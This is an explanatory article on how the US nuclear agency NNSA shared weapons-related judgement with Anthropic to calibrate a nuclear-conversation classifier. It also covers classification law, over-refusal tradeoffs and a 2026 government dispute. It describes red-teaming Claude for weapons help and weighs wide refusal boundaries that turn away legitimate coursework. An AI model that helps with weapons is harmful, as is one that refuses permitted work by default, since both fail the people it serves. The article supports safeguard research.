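# Government sharing of classified weapons knowledge with AI developers to calibrate safeguards

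## Classified weapons knowledge and why AI safeguards need it

Companies that build AI chatbots try to make them refuse help with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons while still answering ordinary science questions. To do this, they must draw a line between content a model may give and content it must withhold because it would help someone make a weapon. For nuclear weapons, government experts know best where that line falls, and much of what they know is secret. Some of that knowledge has nevertheless begun to reach AI developers in a form they can use. The main case so far is a nuclear safeguard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and announced in August 2025.

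### Two questions that look alike

Suppose a reactor engineering student and someone working for a weapons programme both ask a chatbot how uranium fuel changes while it sits in a reactor. The second person cares about the answer because used fuel contains plutonium. Their wording may be identical since, as Anthropic pointed out when it announced the safeguard, the same physics underlies reactors and weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) contrasts a scientist asking about reactors with a spy seeking weapons secrets.

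Answering that opening question does no harm, because any textbook on reactors covers it. But as the questions get narrower, at some point an answer would save a weapons programme real time. A developer can refuse obvious requests, such as one for bomb blueprints, without help. Its staff cannot judge the less obvious cases, where one more figure or comparison would take the conversation beyond coursework. Judging those cases requires knowing which steps in building a weapon are actually hard, and the people who know this mostly learned it inside weapons programmes.

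An over-cautious model refuses legitimate nuclear engineering coursework, as Anthropic notes, while an over-permissive one may help someone who intends harm. People have attempted such misuse, at least in neighbouring fields. According to PBS News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), the company had stopped attempts to use its models for, among other things, research that could have led to biological weapons.

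OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, published in early 2025, shows the limits of testing a model without classified information. OpenAI gave deep research, a tool that searches the web and compiles reports, 87 multiple-choice questions on radiological and nuclear topics, written by a nuclear security fellow at MIT. The model got 74% right. OpenAI concluded that the model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but cautioned that its testers had used no classified information and so could not properly assess some steps in weapons development. It said a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy. The score shows that the model knew a good deal of difficult unclassified material, but the questions could not test whether it could also supply the knowledge a weapons programme lacks.

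OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* says that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". It adds that building a bomb also requires fissile material and specialised equipment, which no chatbot can supply. This is a fair reason to worry less about nuclear weapons than about biological ones, and OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. But the need for material and equipment doesn't help anyone decide which nuclear questions a chatbot should answer.

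### How the secrecy works

Classified information is information that a government legally restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know it. Most American secrets fall under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sorts them by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak. Leaking Confidential information would cause damage to national security, leaking Secret information would cause serious damage, and leaking Top Secret information would cause "exceptionally grave damage". The official who classifies something must be able to identify or describe the damage, and the subject must fall within one of eight categories. One category is the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction, which includes government secrets about chemical and biological weapons. The order applies only to information that the government owns, controls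 or has had produced, and officials may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, limits that matter a great deal for biology.

Access to classified information requires a favourable decision on eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know. Because of the last requirement, a clearance alone gives access to very little. An engineer with clearance to work on submarines, for example, has no claim to read warhead files. Getting clearances for a few employees would help an AI company but not solve its problem, because those employees could read the material but not discuss it with the colleagues who train the model. Under the order, nobody may take classified material off official premises without authorisation, and anyone who passes it outside the executive branch must ensure it gets equivalent protection there.

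The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if combining them reveals an association that the separate facts do not and that itself meets the standard for secrecy. People use chatbots to gather scattered facts into one answer, so a developer that checks a model's statements one at a time, and finds each of them in a public source, could miss what they reveal together.

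Nuclear weapons have a law of their own. The rest of the secrecy system rests almost entirely on executive orders, and nuclear weapons information is, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the most notable exception. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and it created the category of Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *RD/FRD Indicators* (2026), a booklet for officials who write or review classified documents, gives the definition. Restricted Data is all data concerning

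- the design, manufacture or utilisation of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
- the use of that material in the production of energy.

The definition excludes anything the government has declassified. It does not require the government to own or produce the data, which is the basis for the doctrine that such information is "born secret", whoever creates it.

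Restricted Data is also harder to declassify than ordinary classified information. Documents containing only the latter are declassified automatically at a set date or event unless an official exempts them, whereas a document containing Restricted Data stays classified until a Department of Energy reviewer releases it. The department also has its own clearances. A Q clearance allows access to Restricted Data at all three classification levels. An L clearance allows access to ordinary classified information up to the Secret level, but to Restricted Data only at the Confidential level.

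The government has declassified all information on the design and operation of commercial, test and research reactors, so the student's homework is not classified, despite the last item in the definition. However, the Department of Energy cautions reviewers that comparing one of these reactors with a naval reactor may still divulge something classified. It also notes that analysis by American experts can turn information about another country's weapons programme into Restricted Data. Even a simple statement on whether the design is viable would be enough. This is a serious obstacle for AI developers, who test their models largely by asking experts whether the answers are right.

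Controlled unclassified information falls between secret and public. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* defines it as information that requires safeguards or limits on distribution under a law, regulation or government-wide policy, but is not classified under the executive order or the Atomic Energy Act. Companies that receive it must follow the handling rules, but their staff do not need security clearances to read it. This matters a great deal to an AI developer because engineers could work with the material at their own desks and build something from it.

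None of these categories measures danger directly. For example, officials can classify the size of the nuclear stockpile, though knowing it would not help anyone build a bomb. In 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions to classify and 49 million derivative ones, which carry existing secrets over into new documents. The Knight First Amendment Institute considers much of this classification needless. Even with the full list of what is classified, a developer deciding what its safeguards should block would need someone who understands the weapons to say which parts of the list matter and which unclassified facts become dangerous in combination.

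### Who holds the nuclear knowledge

In the United States, that person usually works for NNSA, the part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, or for one of its laboratories. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design the nuclear parts of warheads, and Sandia designs most of the other parts. The Department of Defense shares authority over a related category, Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name and mainly concerns the military's use of the weapons. Congress created this category in 1954 because military personnel changed posts too often to wait for Q clearances.

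The knowledge is restricted to particular computers as well as particular people. Staff may handle classified material only in a secure environment, a computing system that the government has approved for the purpose. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that it described as the first to receive enterprise authorisation to process Secret Restricted Data. Because of these restrictions, NNSA cannot simply send its files to an AI company. Either the company's model is brought into a secure environment to work with the classified material, or someone at NNSA writes a less revealing version and sends that.

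### Where a developer would use the boundary

A developer can apply a boundary at several points in a model's life. The earliest is before training, when it can remove dangerous documents from the data. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) mentions filtering and classification among the steps the company uses to clean its training data, but doesn't say what they remove. Such a filter has to work automatically across an enormous number of documents, and it has to catch the dangerous ones without removing so much that the model becomes a poor tutor for the engineering student.

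Refusal training comes afterwards, when the developer trains the model on examples until it declines certain requests. OpenAI compared deep research before and after applying safety measures, using long-form questions about making biological threats. Without web browsing, the earlier version scored above 20% in every category. The later version reliably refused, and scored zero on all the steps needed for physical success. That is a large effect, but the comparison also suggests that the model keeps the knowledge and has only learned to decline, and that it declines only the kinds of request the developer thought to train on.

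The most important safeguard here is the classifier, an AI system that runs while people use the model and labels text as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares its nuclear classifier to an email spam filter. What happens after a label varies. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes small automated systems that check for restricted biology tasks and harmful outputs. When one of them fires, the request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability. Some users with legitimate work therefore get the weaker model, which Anthropic accepted because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Classifiers are also the easiest of these safeguards to revise, since a developer can retrain a small separate system without changing the main model. This makes them the natural place to use new information from a government agency.

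### Counting the mistakes

If 10 of 1,000 conversations about nuclear topics are truly concerning, a classifier might flag 9 of them along with 18 harmless ones. Its detection rate, the share of concerning conversations that it flags, is then 9 out of 10, or 90%. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are concerning, is 9 out of 27, or about 33%. The other two thirds of the flagged conversations are false positives. These measures are easy to mix up. Axios had to correct its story on the Anthropic classifier after describing harmful conversations that the tool had missed as benign ones that it had flagged.

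Most classifiers produce a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system flags a conversation. Moving that threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. With invented figures for the same 1,000 conversations:

| Threshold | Concerning flagged (of 10) | Benign flagged (of 990) | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 60% | 75% |
| Middle | 9 | 18 | 90% | 33% |
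| Low | 10 | 90 | 100% | 10% |

Any competent engineer can produce a table like this and pick a row. Calibrating a weapons safeguard is harder because it means adjusting the safeguard to draw the line where the real danger begins. The example assumed that 10 conversations were truly concerning, but in practice somebody has to read the conversations and decide. If the developer's staff put textbook material among the 10 and overlook a dangerous exchange among the 990, the percentages in the table will look just as good even though the classifier has learned to draw the line in the wrong place.

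On many subjects, AI developers can label test requests as harmful or legitimate without much difficulty. Anthropic tested its Claude Haiku 5.5 model on 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests about elections, and the model refused one of the legitimate ones (0.33%). Anthropic could run that test because its policy staff can tell voter intimidation from a question about polling hours. Writing a similar set of nuclear requests, with hard cases and correct labels, takes someone who knows what a weapons programme would want to find out. People with that knowledge generally have a security clearance and a legal duty not to explain the labels.

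Looking for a way around that duty raises three questions. Can a government share a boundary without revealing the secret that determines it? Has any government done so, and how well did it work? Should governments do the same for biology, where the dangerous knowledge is less confined to one agency's files?

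## Why whoever draws the boundary must hold the dangerous knowledge

A government could hand an AI developer the boundary and keep the secret, provided that nobody could work out one from the other. With weapons the two are hard to separate, and a short argument shows why:

1. To place a text on the correct side of the boundary, someone must know whether it would help a weapon-maker.
2. To know whether it would help, they must know which steps in making the weapon are hard and what solves them.
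3. That is the same knowledge that the safeguard withholds.
4. Whoever draws the boundary correctly must therefore hold the dangerous knowledge.
5. An AI developer lacks that knowledge, or should not have it.

A developer that accepts this argument has three options. It can acquire the knowledge, which creates another place it could leak from. It can draw the boundary without the knowledge. Or it can rely on someone who already has the knowledge, and trust a judgement that its own staff can't verify. None of these is attractive, so the argument is worth examining closely. Most of it holds up, but nearly every step is weaker than it seems.

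### Recognising danger and producing it

People who know nothing about weapons can sometimes tell whether a text is dangerous. If a user announces that he is planning an attack, it hardly matters what he asks next, and a passage copied from an undergraduate textbook is almost certainly harmless. These judgments rely on who is asking or where the text came from. They fail when a polite, well-read user keeps quiet about his purpose and asks for something that no textbook contains, and a nuclear safeguard has to handle that case.

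The claim that judging a text requires knowing how to solve the hard steps is easier to dispute, because recognising danger generally takes less knowledge than producing it. A customs officer, for example, can learn to spot a controlled machine part without being able to make one. Los Alamos National Laboratory relies on this difference when its employees write about a potentially classified subject. They must show the document to a derivative classifier, a colleague who decides whether it contains anything the government has already classified. The classifier checks it against a guide that lists which items are secret, which doesn't require knowing how to design a warhead.

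Derivative classifiers still need a lot of knowledge. According to *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018), candidates must have a Q clearance, prove their competence in the subject and pass a test, which they retake every two years. Nearly all are senior staff with a background in physical science or engineering. Even within their authorised subjects, they should turn down a document if they feel they lack the technical expertise to review it. They have to consider what a reader could infer from the text, and they can't assume that something is unclassified because the guide doesn't mention it.

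Finer judgements about what is dangerous require more knowledge. Suppose a chatbot gives a figure for some step in weapons work. A reviewer needs to know which steps are sensitive to recognise that the figure concerns one of them, and needs to know whether the figure is right to judge whether it would help anyone. A developer can rely on the coarser judgement if it is willing to block both right and wrong answers, along with much harmless material on the same subject.

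Recognition is harder still when the danger lies in a combination of individually harmless facts. If no guide covers a compilation of nuclear information, the director of the Department of Energy's Office of Classification decides whether it is classified. Sinkula also warns that an email exchange can become classified when a recipient adds comments to the original message, and a conversation with a chatbot builds on earlier messages in a similar way.

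### What a bare list of hard steps would reveal

If recognising danger takes less knowledge than producing it, the people who draw the line may need only the less dangerous part, such as a list of the hard steps without their solutions. Even that list would help a weapons programme, because one that knew which problems had held up its predecessors could stop wasting effort on the others.

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal too much. Under a policy that the Department of Energy restated in 2014, people with access to Restricted Data may not confirm or expand on the status or accuracy of classified information that has already become public. According to a briefing from EFCOG, an association of the department's contractors, a comment from someone with a clearance draws attention to the information and may confirm that it is classified or correct. The policy is still in the federal regulations,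 according to their online edition, the eCFR. It is another obstacle to asking a weapons designer which of a model's answers are right.

In another respect, drawing the line takes more knowledge than building the weapon. *DoDM 5200.45* (2025), the Department of Defense's manual for writing classification guides, lists what officials should find out before they classify anything scientific or technical: what has been published at home and abroad, what is known but unpublished in the United States and in friendly and unfriendly countries, and how much foreigners know about the unpublished American work. A warhead designer might know the unpublished American work thoroughly but very little of the rest.

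An institution, rather than one person, usually holds the dangerous knowledge. The National Archives notes in a handbook on classification guides that subject experts, security staff and future users of the guide should all help the responsible official make decisions. An AI developer that hired one retired weapons designer would therefore gain only part of what the institution knows.

### What the model may know already

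The last premise, that the developer lacks the knowledge, is true of its staff but may be false of its model. Nobody can read all the text that goes into training a large model, and the model may have picked up scattered facts that no employee has ever noticed or connected. A company that declines to learn a secret, on the ground that it should not have it, may be keeping its staff ignorant of something its product will tell a customer. (Such an answer may even count as Restricted Data from the moment the model writes it.)

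This makes a safeguard more necessary but doesn't make the line easier to draw. The developer could ask the model to rate how dangerous its own answers are, but nobody at the company could tell whether the ratings were right. An outside expert, like the one OpenAI brought in for its nuclear test questions, can help only with what that expert knows. Without government help, a developer has to guess about the classified part of the subject.

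### The cost of drawing the line blind

An example with invented figures illustrates the consequences of guessing where the boundary lies. Suppose a developer receives 10,000 questions about nuclear topics and can score each one for hazard from 0 to 100, with the scores spread evenly. The true boundary is at 80, so 8,000 questions are harmless and 2,000 are hazardous. The developer's staff can tell that questions below 65 are ordinary coursework and that questions above 95 are plainly about building a bomb, but they know only that the boundary lies somewhere between those two scores.

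If the developer blocks everything from 65 upwards, it stops all the hazardous questions but also refuses 1,500 of the 8,000 harmless ones, nearly a fifth. Blocking only from 95 upwards refuses no harmless questions but lets through 1,500 of the 2,000 hazardous ones. Drawing a wide boundary takes little knowledge, but it prevents some legitimate questions from being answered.

Choosing the midpoint would put the line at 80, which happens to be right. But the developer would have made the same choice wherever in the range the true line was. If the true line had been at 70, the developer would have answered 1,000 hazardous questions, and if it had been at 90, the developer would have refused 1,000 harmless ones.

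A developer that worries more about weapons than about complaints will set its line below the midpoint of the range it considers possible. Suppose it considers every position between 65 and 95 equally likely, and counts one hazardous answer as nine times as bad as one needless refusal. Raising its line by another point is then worthwhile only while the odds are better than nine to one that the true line is higher still. This holds up to 68, where there is a one-in-ten chance that the true line is lower. The developer therefore blocks from 68 and refuses 1,200 harmless questions. Its choice is rational given what it knows, but it refuses most of those questions because it doesn't know where the true line is.

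Now suppose someone who knows the true line tells the developer only that it lies above 75. The developer can block from 75, still stop every hazardous question, and cut needless refusals from 1,500 to 500, without learning where the line is or why it is there. Even a vague hint can therefore help a lot, as long as it is true.

The example assumes that people without weapons knowledge can rank questions correctly by hazard and lack only the cut-off. In practice they would also get some of the ranking wrong, especially where the danger lies in combining harmless facts. The example also assumes that questions are spread evenly, but most people who ask about nuclear physics ask easy questions that fall far below any plausible line. A wide boundary would therefore refuse a smaller share of harmless questions than the example suggests. Those refusals would mostly affect people who work in the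 field, because they ask the advanced questions.

### Drawing, applying and checking

Someone has to draw the boundary, someone has to apply it to particular texts, and someone should check the results. These three jobs don't all require the same knowledge, and the classification system shows how far a government can separate them.

Deciding whether information should be secret at all is harder than choosing its level or how long to protect it, according to Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, written at Oak Ridge for the Department of Energy. General definitions don't settle the matter. The department's Sigma 18 access category, for example, covers information that would allow or significantly help a country or group to make a credible nuclear weapon based on a proven American one. This comes close to what an AI developer would want its model to withhold, and anyone can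 read the definition in Sinkula's handbook. But the definition alone doesn't enable a developer to sort difficult questions, because someone still has to decide which information would help significantly. For Sigma 18, NNSA makes that decision.

Officials record their decisions in classification guides so that other people can apply them. The Department of Energy had 128 guides in 2022, all in machine-readable form, so software could in principle help to apply them inside a secure environment. A guide is nearly what an AI developer needs, because it explains the boundary to people who did not draw it. But many guides are secret too. The Department of Defense's *Instructions for Developing Security Classification Guides* (2013) required officials to classify a guide if its contents called for it, and forbade them to release any guide to the public. The 2025 manual that replaced it keeps the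 ban even for guides with no classified content, because a collection of unclassified entries may point to critical information. When a guide's title is classified, the Department of Defense lists the guide under a harmless short title.

Classification guides are sensitive because they have to be specific to be useful. If the entries lack detail, the 2025 manual warns, the people applying them will make their own interpretations and classify too much or too little. In 2013 the Department of Defense gave a model of a good entry: a document is unclassified if it does not reveal X, Confidential if it reveals X, and Secret if it reveals both X and Y. If real terms replaced the letters, a foreign weapons programme could learn from that line that X matters and that X together with Y matters more. At Los Alamos, only derivative classifiers may possess the guides. Other staff can get extracts from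 some of them, which contain the reasons for secrecy and some broad guidance. The extracts are safer to hand out because they omit the specific entries, but a reviewer needs those entries.

This is good evidence for the paradox, since the officials who wrote these rules wanted thousands of people to apply them consistently and so had every reason to make guides easy to share. Even so, they could share them only with other people who had clearances. It is weaker evidence that nobody could write a shareable version for an AI developer, because a guide has to identify all kinds of secrets, including some that would not help anyone build a weapon. A safeguard needs to cover only the dangerous ones, and it can err on the side of caution in a way that classifiers at Los Alamos may not. Sinkula counts marking a document too highly as a misclassification.

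To check whether the boundary is in the right place, an outside auditor needs the same knowledge as whoever drew it. In the invented example, that is the knowledge used to set the line at 80. An auditor without it could still put textbook questions to the safeguard and count the refusals, which would expose a boundary that was much too wide. The auditor could also measure how often two cleared reviewers give the same text the same label. But reviewers who work from the same guide will tend to repeat its mistakes, and their agreement would not reveal a dangerous text that both had passed.

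At Los Alamos, everyone who reviews a disputed classification decision has access to the classified information at issue. An employee can appeal to the laboratory's Classification Office, and from there through NNSA to the Department of Energy's Office of Classification, or can appeal directly to the department's office. Appeals about Restricted Data end at that office, whose director made the original decision about what to classify.

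### Lists of illegal images

Online companies have a similar problem with images of child sexual abuse. They want to find and remove these images, but possessing them is a crime, so a company can't just build its own reference collection. A few authorised organisations do this work for everyone else, including the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. The Internet Watch Foundation is a charity and, according to the news site MyJoyOnline, one of only a few organisations in the world licensed to search for such material.

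These organisations examine each image and, if it is illegal, add its hash, a short code computed from the file, to a list. Companies compare the hashes of uploaded files with those on the list and can remove a match without anyone looking at the picture. They have to trust the people who compiled the list, and the Internet Watch Foundation's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* assures them that the foundation's staff have verified every hash they contribute.

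In 2023 NCMEC commissioned the first independent audit of any such list. The content moderation company Concentrix (2024) carried it out with nine moderators, whom it trained and who had to pass fingerprint-based background checks. They worked at NCMEC's secure site in Rochester, New York, and took about eight weeks to review all 538,922 images and videos twice against the definition in federal law. They found 59 exceptions, or about one in 9,000. Fifty did not meet the legal definition, five were cartoons or anime that also fell outside it, two would not play, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

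The result is impressive, but the auditors needed the same access as the people who compiled the list, because they had to look at everything again. They could find items that did not belong on the list, but they could not find illegal images that were missing from it. The audit therefore established the list's precision, at roughly 99.99%, but not its detection rate.

Hash lists show that people can apply a boundary without any dangerous knowledge. Nuclear safeguards can't copy the method directly, because a hash identifies a file that somebody has already examined, while a user can phrase the same nuclear question in countless ways. Outsiders also face different obstacles to judging the material themselves. With images, the main obstacle is getting legal permission to look, and once Concentrix's moderators had it, they could decide almost every case after some training. By contrast, most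 people with permission to read a secret nuclear document still wouldn't know which sentence mattered.

AI image generators have made hash lists less adequate because they produce new pictures that nobody has examined. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that a developer could find out whether its model could make illegal images only by trying to make them, and risked committing an offence if it succeeded. The British Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that, because of this legal risk, developers could not identify when their safeguards failed.

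Britain has since decided to let some developers handle the forbidden material under supervision. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, lets ministers make regulations creating legal defences for people they authorise to test whether a technology can produce prohibited material. The section protects no one until ministers make those regulations. Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, charge for it and withdraw it. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

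A similar authorisation for testing models' nuclear knowledge would let AI developers lawfully collect a model's most alarming answers, but their main difficulty would remain. Their staff still could not tell which answers would help a weapons programme. Someone at an agency such as NNSA would have to give them a list of warning signs, or label examples without explaining the labels.

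## How the US nuclear agency and Anthropic built a nuclear classifier

NNSA staff spent about a year testing Claude on a Top Secret system. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that a conversation is heading towards weapons work, and Anthropic built its classifier from that list.

### Testing Claude on a Top Secret system

Anthropic says it began working with NNSA and the national laboratories in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* first made the work public that November. NNSA staff began by red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which means they tried to make the model misbehave, in this case by helping someone develop a weapon. They then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, in a pilot programme planned to run through February 2025. Anthropic was still working with NNSA on these evaluations when it announced the classifier in August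 2025.

NNSA's experts could not use an ordinary chatbot account because any secrets they typed would go to the company's servers. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare Claude for government use, and NNSA tested the model in a Top Secret environment. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, in such an environment. Testers there could ask questions that drew on classified knowledge and judge the answers against it, which OpenAI's testers could not do when they examined deep research because they had no such knowledge.

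Wendin Smith, the official who spoke for NNSA about the testing, was responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation. People in that field try to stop other countries and groups from getting nuclear weapons, so they have reason to know both what American designers know and what a newcomer would lack.

In this first stage, Anthropic gave the government access to the model but published almost nothing about the findings because they were sensitive. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could do their own testing.

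Anthropic is much more open about biology than about nuclear risks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes how outside experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and then rated that help from 0 to 4. The biology experts' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. The card also includes the scoring rubric and the results of several automated tests. Its table of contents lists no nuclear evaluation, whereas an earlier card included nuclear risks under a heading with chemical, biological and radiological ones.

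NNSA may still have been testing despite this. The September card follows Anthropic's own risk thresholds, which include chemical and biological weapons but have no separate category for nuclear ones. And if NNSA had tested the model and kept the results secret, the card might look much the same. But readers can't tell from the card how much Fable 5.1 would help a nuclear weapons programme, or whether anyone with the knowledge to judge has assessed this.

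### A list that NNSA could share

Red-teaming findings go out of date quickly because they apply to a particular model, and Anthropic soon replaced Claude 3 Sonnet, the model NNSA tested. An indicator list describes conversations rather than a model, so a developer can keep using it when the model changes, and other developers could use it too.

NNSA drew on its red teaming to write the list. According to Anthropic, the list was meant to separate potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. If the company's account of a year's testing is roughly right, NNSA handed over the list around spring 2025, leaving the two sides only a few months to build and test the classifier before the August announcement.

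Anthropic called it crucial that NNSA had written the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with the company's team, but did not name the level. The most likely level is controlled unclassified information, which staff without security clearances may read but not share freely. Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams worked directly from the list to build a classifier that runs on a commercial service, which would have been very hard with a classified document. But Anthropic left the list out of its announcement, so it was probably not meant for the public either.

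NNSA gave Anthropic the list but kept the classified knowledge behind it, so Anthropic could not check whether the list was complete. If even naming some step in weapons work would help a foreign programme, NNSA would have to leave the step out or cover it with a broader heading. The classifier might miss conversations about an omitted step, while a broader heading would also take in harmless subjects. Anthropic's staff could not tell from the list whether NNSA had done either, and had to trust the agency.

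### Building and checking the classifier

A developer can turn a list like this into a classifier in two main ways. It can give a language model the list along with each conversation and ask whether any indicators are present. Or it can collect many example conversations, label them using the list, and train a smaller model to reproduce the labels. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that its teams turned the list into a real-time classifier. Axios reported that the company used synthetic prompts, which are invented messages to the chatbot, to train and test the system. Anthropic itself describes using them for testing.

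The invented messages solved a problem of secrecy on both sides. The most natural test would have been to run the classifier on real conversations and have NNSA's experts mark its mistakes. But those conversations belonged to Anthropic's users, and the company needed to protect their privacy. NNSA, for its part, could not send over classified material for Anthropic to test the classifier on. The two sides settled on this procedure:

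1. NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate several hundred more, some concerning and some benign. An Anthropic spokesperson put the number at over 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
3. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results.
4. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the labels that the prompts ought to have.
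5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and the two sides went round again.

In a hypothetical round, NNSA supplies a harmless question about how hospitals obtain radioactive material for scans. Anthropic generates twenty variations, written as if by a nurse, a journalist, a worried patient and so on. The classifier passes nineteen and flags the one in which a hospital supplier asks about quantities. NNSA confirms that this one is harmless too. Anthropic now knows that the classifier reacts too strongly to questions about amounts in a medical setting, and it can correct this before the next round. It has learned something about the boundary between harmless and dangerous questions without being told what would make a question about amounts dangerous.

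NNSA's answers in these rounds still revealed some information, because Anthropic learned from each confirmed label which side of the boundary a prompt fell on. A careless reply about a weapons question could also have broken the rule against confirming classified information that has become public. The procedure made this easier to avoid because NNSA had supplied the examples Anthropic worked from, which gave it some control over the subjects that came up. NNSA also had to judge only whether a prompt was concerning, based on where the conversation was going, and did not have to say whether any technical claim was true.

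Anthropic considered the gap between a national security agency and a private company the hardest part of the project. This is plausible, because building a classifier from a list of topics and a few hundred examples is routine for an AI developer, but a company can't get the list or the checking without a willing agency.

Because of the privacy rule, NNSA's experts saw only invented conversations in the procedure Anthropic describes, though they were the ones who could recognise a dangerous one. When the classifier later flagged real conversations, Anthropic's staff, who lacked the experts' knowledge, decided which were benign. They could do this confidently when people were plainly discussing the news. A polite, technically advanced conversation near the boundary between benign and dangerous would be much harder to judge, and Anthropic most needed NNSA's help with that kind.

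### On Claude's traffic, and on offer to other companies

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. By the August announcement, Anthropic was already using it to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an "experimental addition" to its safeguards. The company did not give the percentage or say that a flag would stop Claude from answering. It described the classifier as part of its system for identifying misuse, in which a second tool reviews and summarises several flagged conversations together, providing context for judging whether the original flag was justified.

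This arrangement lets Anthropic use the government's knowledge to screen private conversations without the government reading them. Anthropic ran the classifier, and the announcement mentions no arrangement for passing flagged conversations to NNSA. Users might well care about that, since the classifier can mistakenly flag people who have done nothing wrong.

A user whom Claude turns away can try another company's model. Anthropic therefore said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The company hoped that any AI developer could use the partnership as a blueprint for building similar safeguards with NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

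Other developers could easily adopt some parts of the approach. A classifier reads text, and a dangerous conversation looks much the same whichever chatbot takes part. Another developer could also copy the procedure for generating and checking test prompts from Anthropic's description. But NNSA supplied the indicator list and did the checking. A second company would presumably need the agency's permission to use the list, and would need its staff's time to get the same assurance that its classifier correctly separates dangerous conversations from harmless ones. The approach also does little for models that people can download, because anyone running one can leave the classifier out.

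Companies were free to ignore the offer, and some had reason to give it low priority. OpenAI, for example, was more concerned with biological and chemical threats. It is unclear whether any other developer has adopted the classifier or made a similar arrangement with NNSA.

Anthropic and the Department of Energy announced a multi-year partnership under the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. Anthropic said it hoped to expand their existing arrangements, with plans covering energy, the life sciences and scientific productivity. The company listed the co-development of the nuclear classifier among its past projects with the department, which suggests that development had finished, though NNSA could still have been testing new models.

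### The dispute of 2026

In November 2024, shortly after Donald Trump's election, Axios asked whether safety testing partnerships like this one would survive the change of government. This one did, and Anthropic announced the classifier seven months into the new administration. A later dispute over how the military could use Claude threatened the partnership.

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI deals worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to employ weapons without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for every lawful purpose and gave the company until Friday 27 February 2026 to agree. According to the Washington Post, one of the last disputes was over whether the military could use Claude to shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United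 States. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, according to *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) in the trade publication Exchange Monitor.

The order affected the nuclear laboratories. Claude was available across Lawrence Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed Anthropic from its main list of approved suppliers. Reports differ on how quickly agencies had to comply. Salem wrote that agencies had six months to phase out the technology, while PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that the Pentagon had six months and most other agencies had to stop at once.

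An NNSA spokesperson told Salem in early March that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. The spokesperson did not say what would happen to the nuclear work in the meantime. The department did not respond when FedScoop asked about its plans for phasing out Claude.

The order may not have covered everything NNSA did with Anthropic. Red teaming requires the agency to run Claude on a government system, which is a use of Anthropic's technology on any ordinary reading. Reviewing test scores and commenting on them is not clearly such a use. The classifier runs on Anthropic's own service and doesn't need NNSA staff to operate it, so an order to federal agencies could stop new testing and advice while leaving the existing safeguard in place.

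On 5 March, the Pentagon separately and formally notified Anthropic that it considered the company and its products a supply chain risk. That label could force other government contractors to stop using Claude, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, so a Pentagon label does not govern its contracts, but the label might still have affected the work through suppliers. Hegseth had declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would include Amazon, which sells cloud services to the military and had helped prepare Claude for government use.

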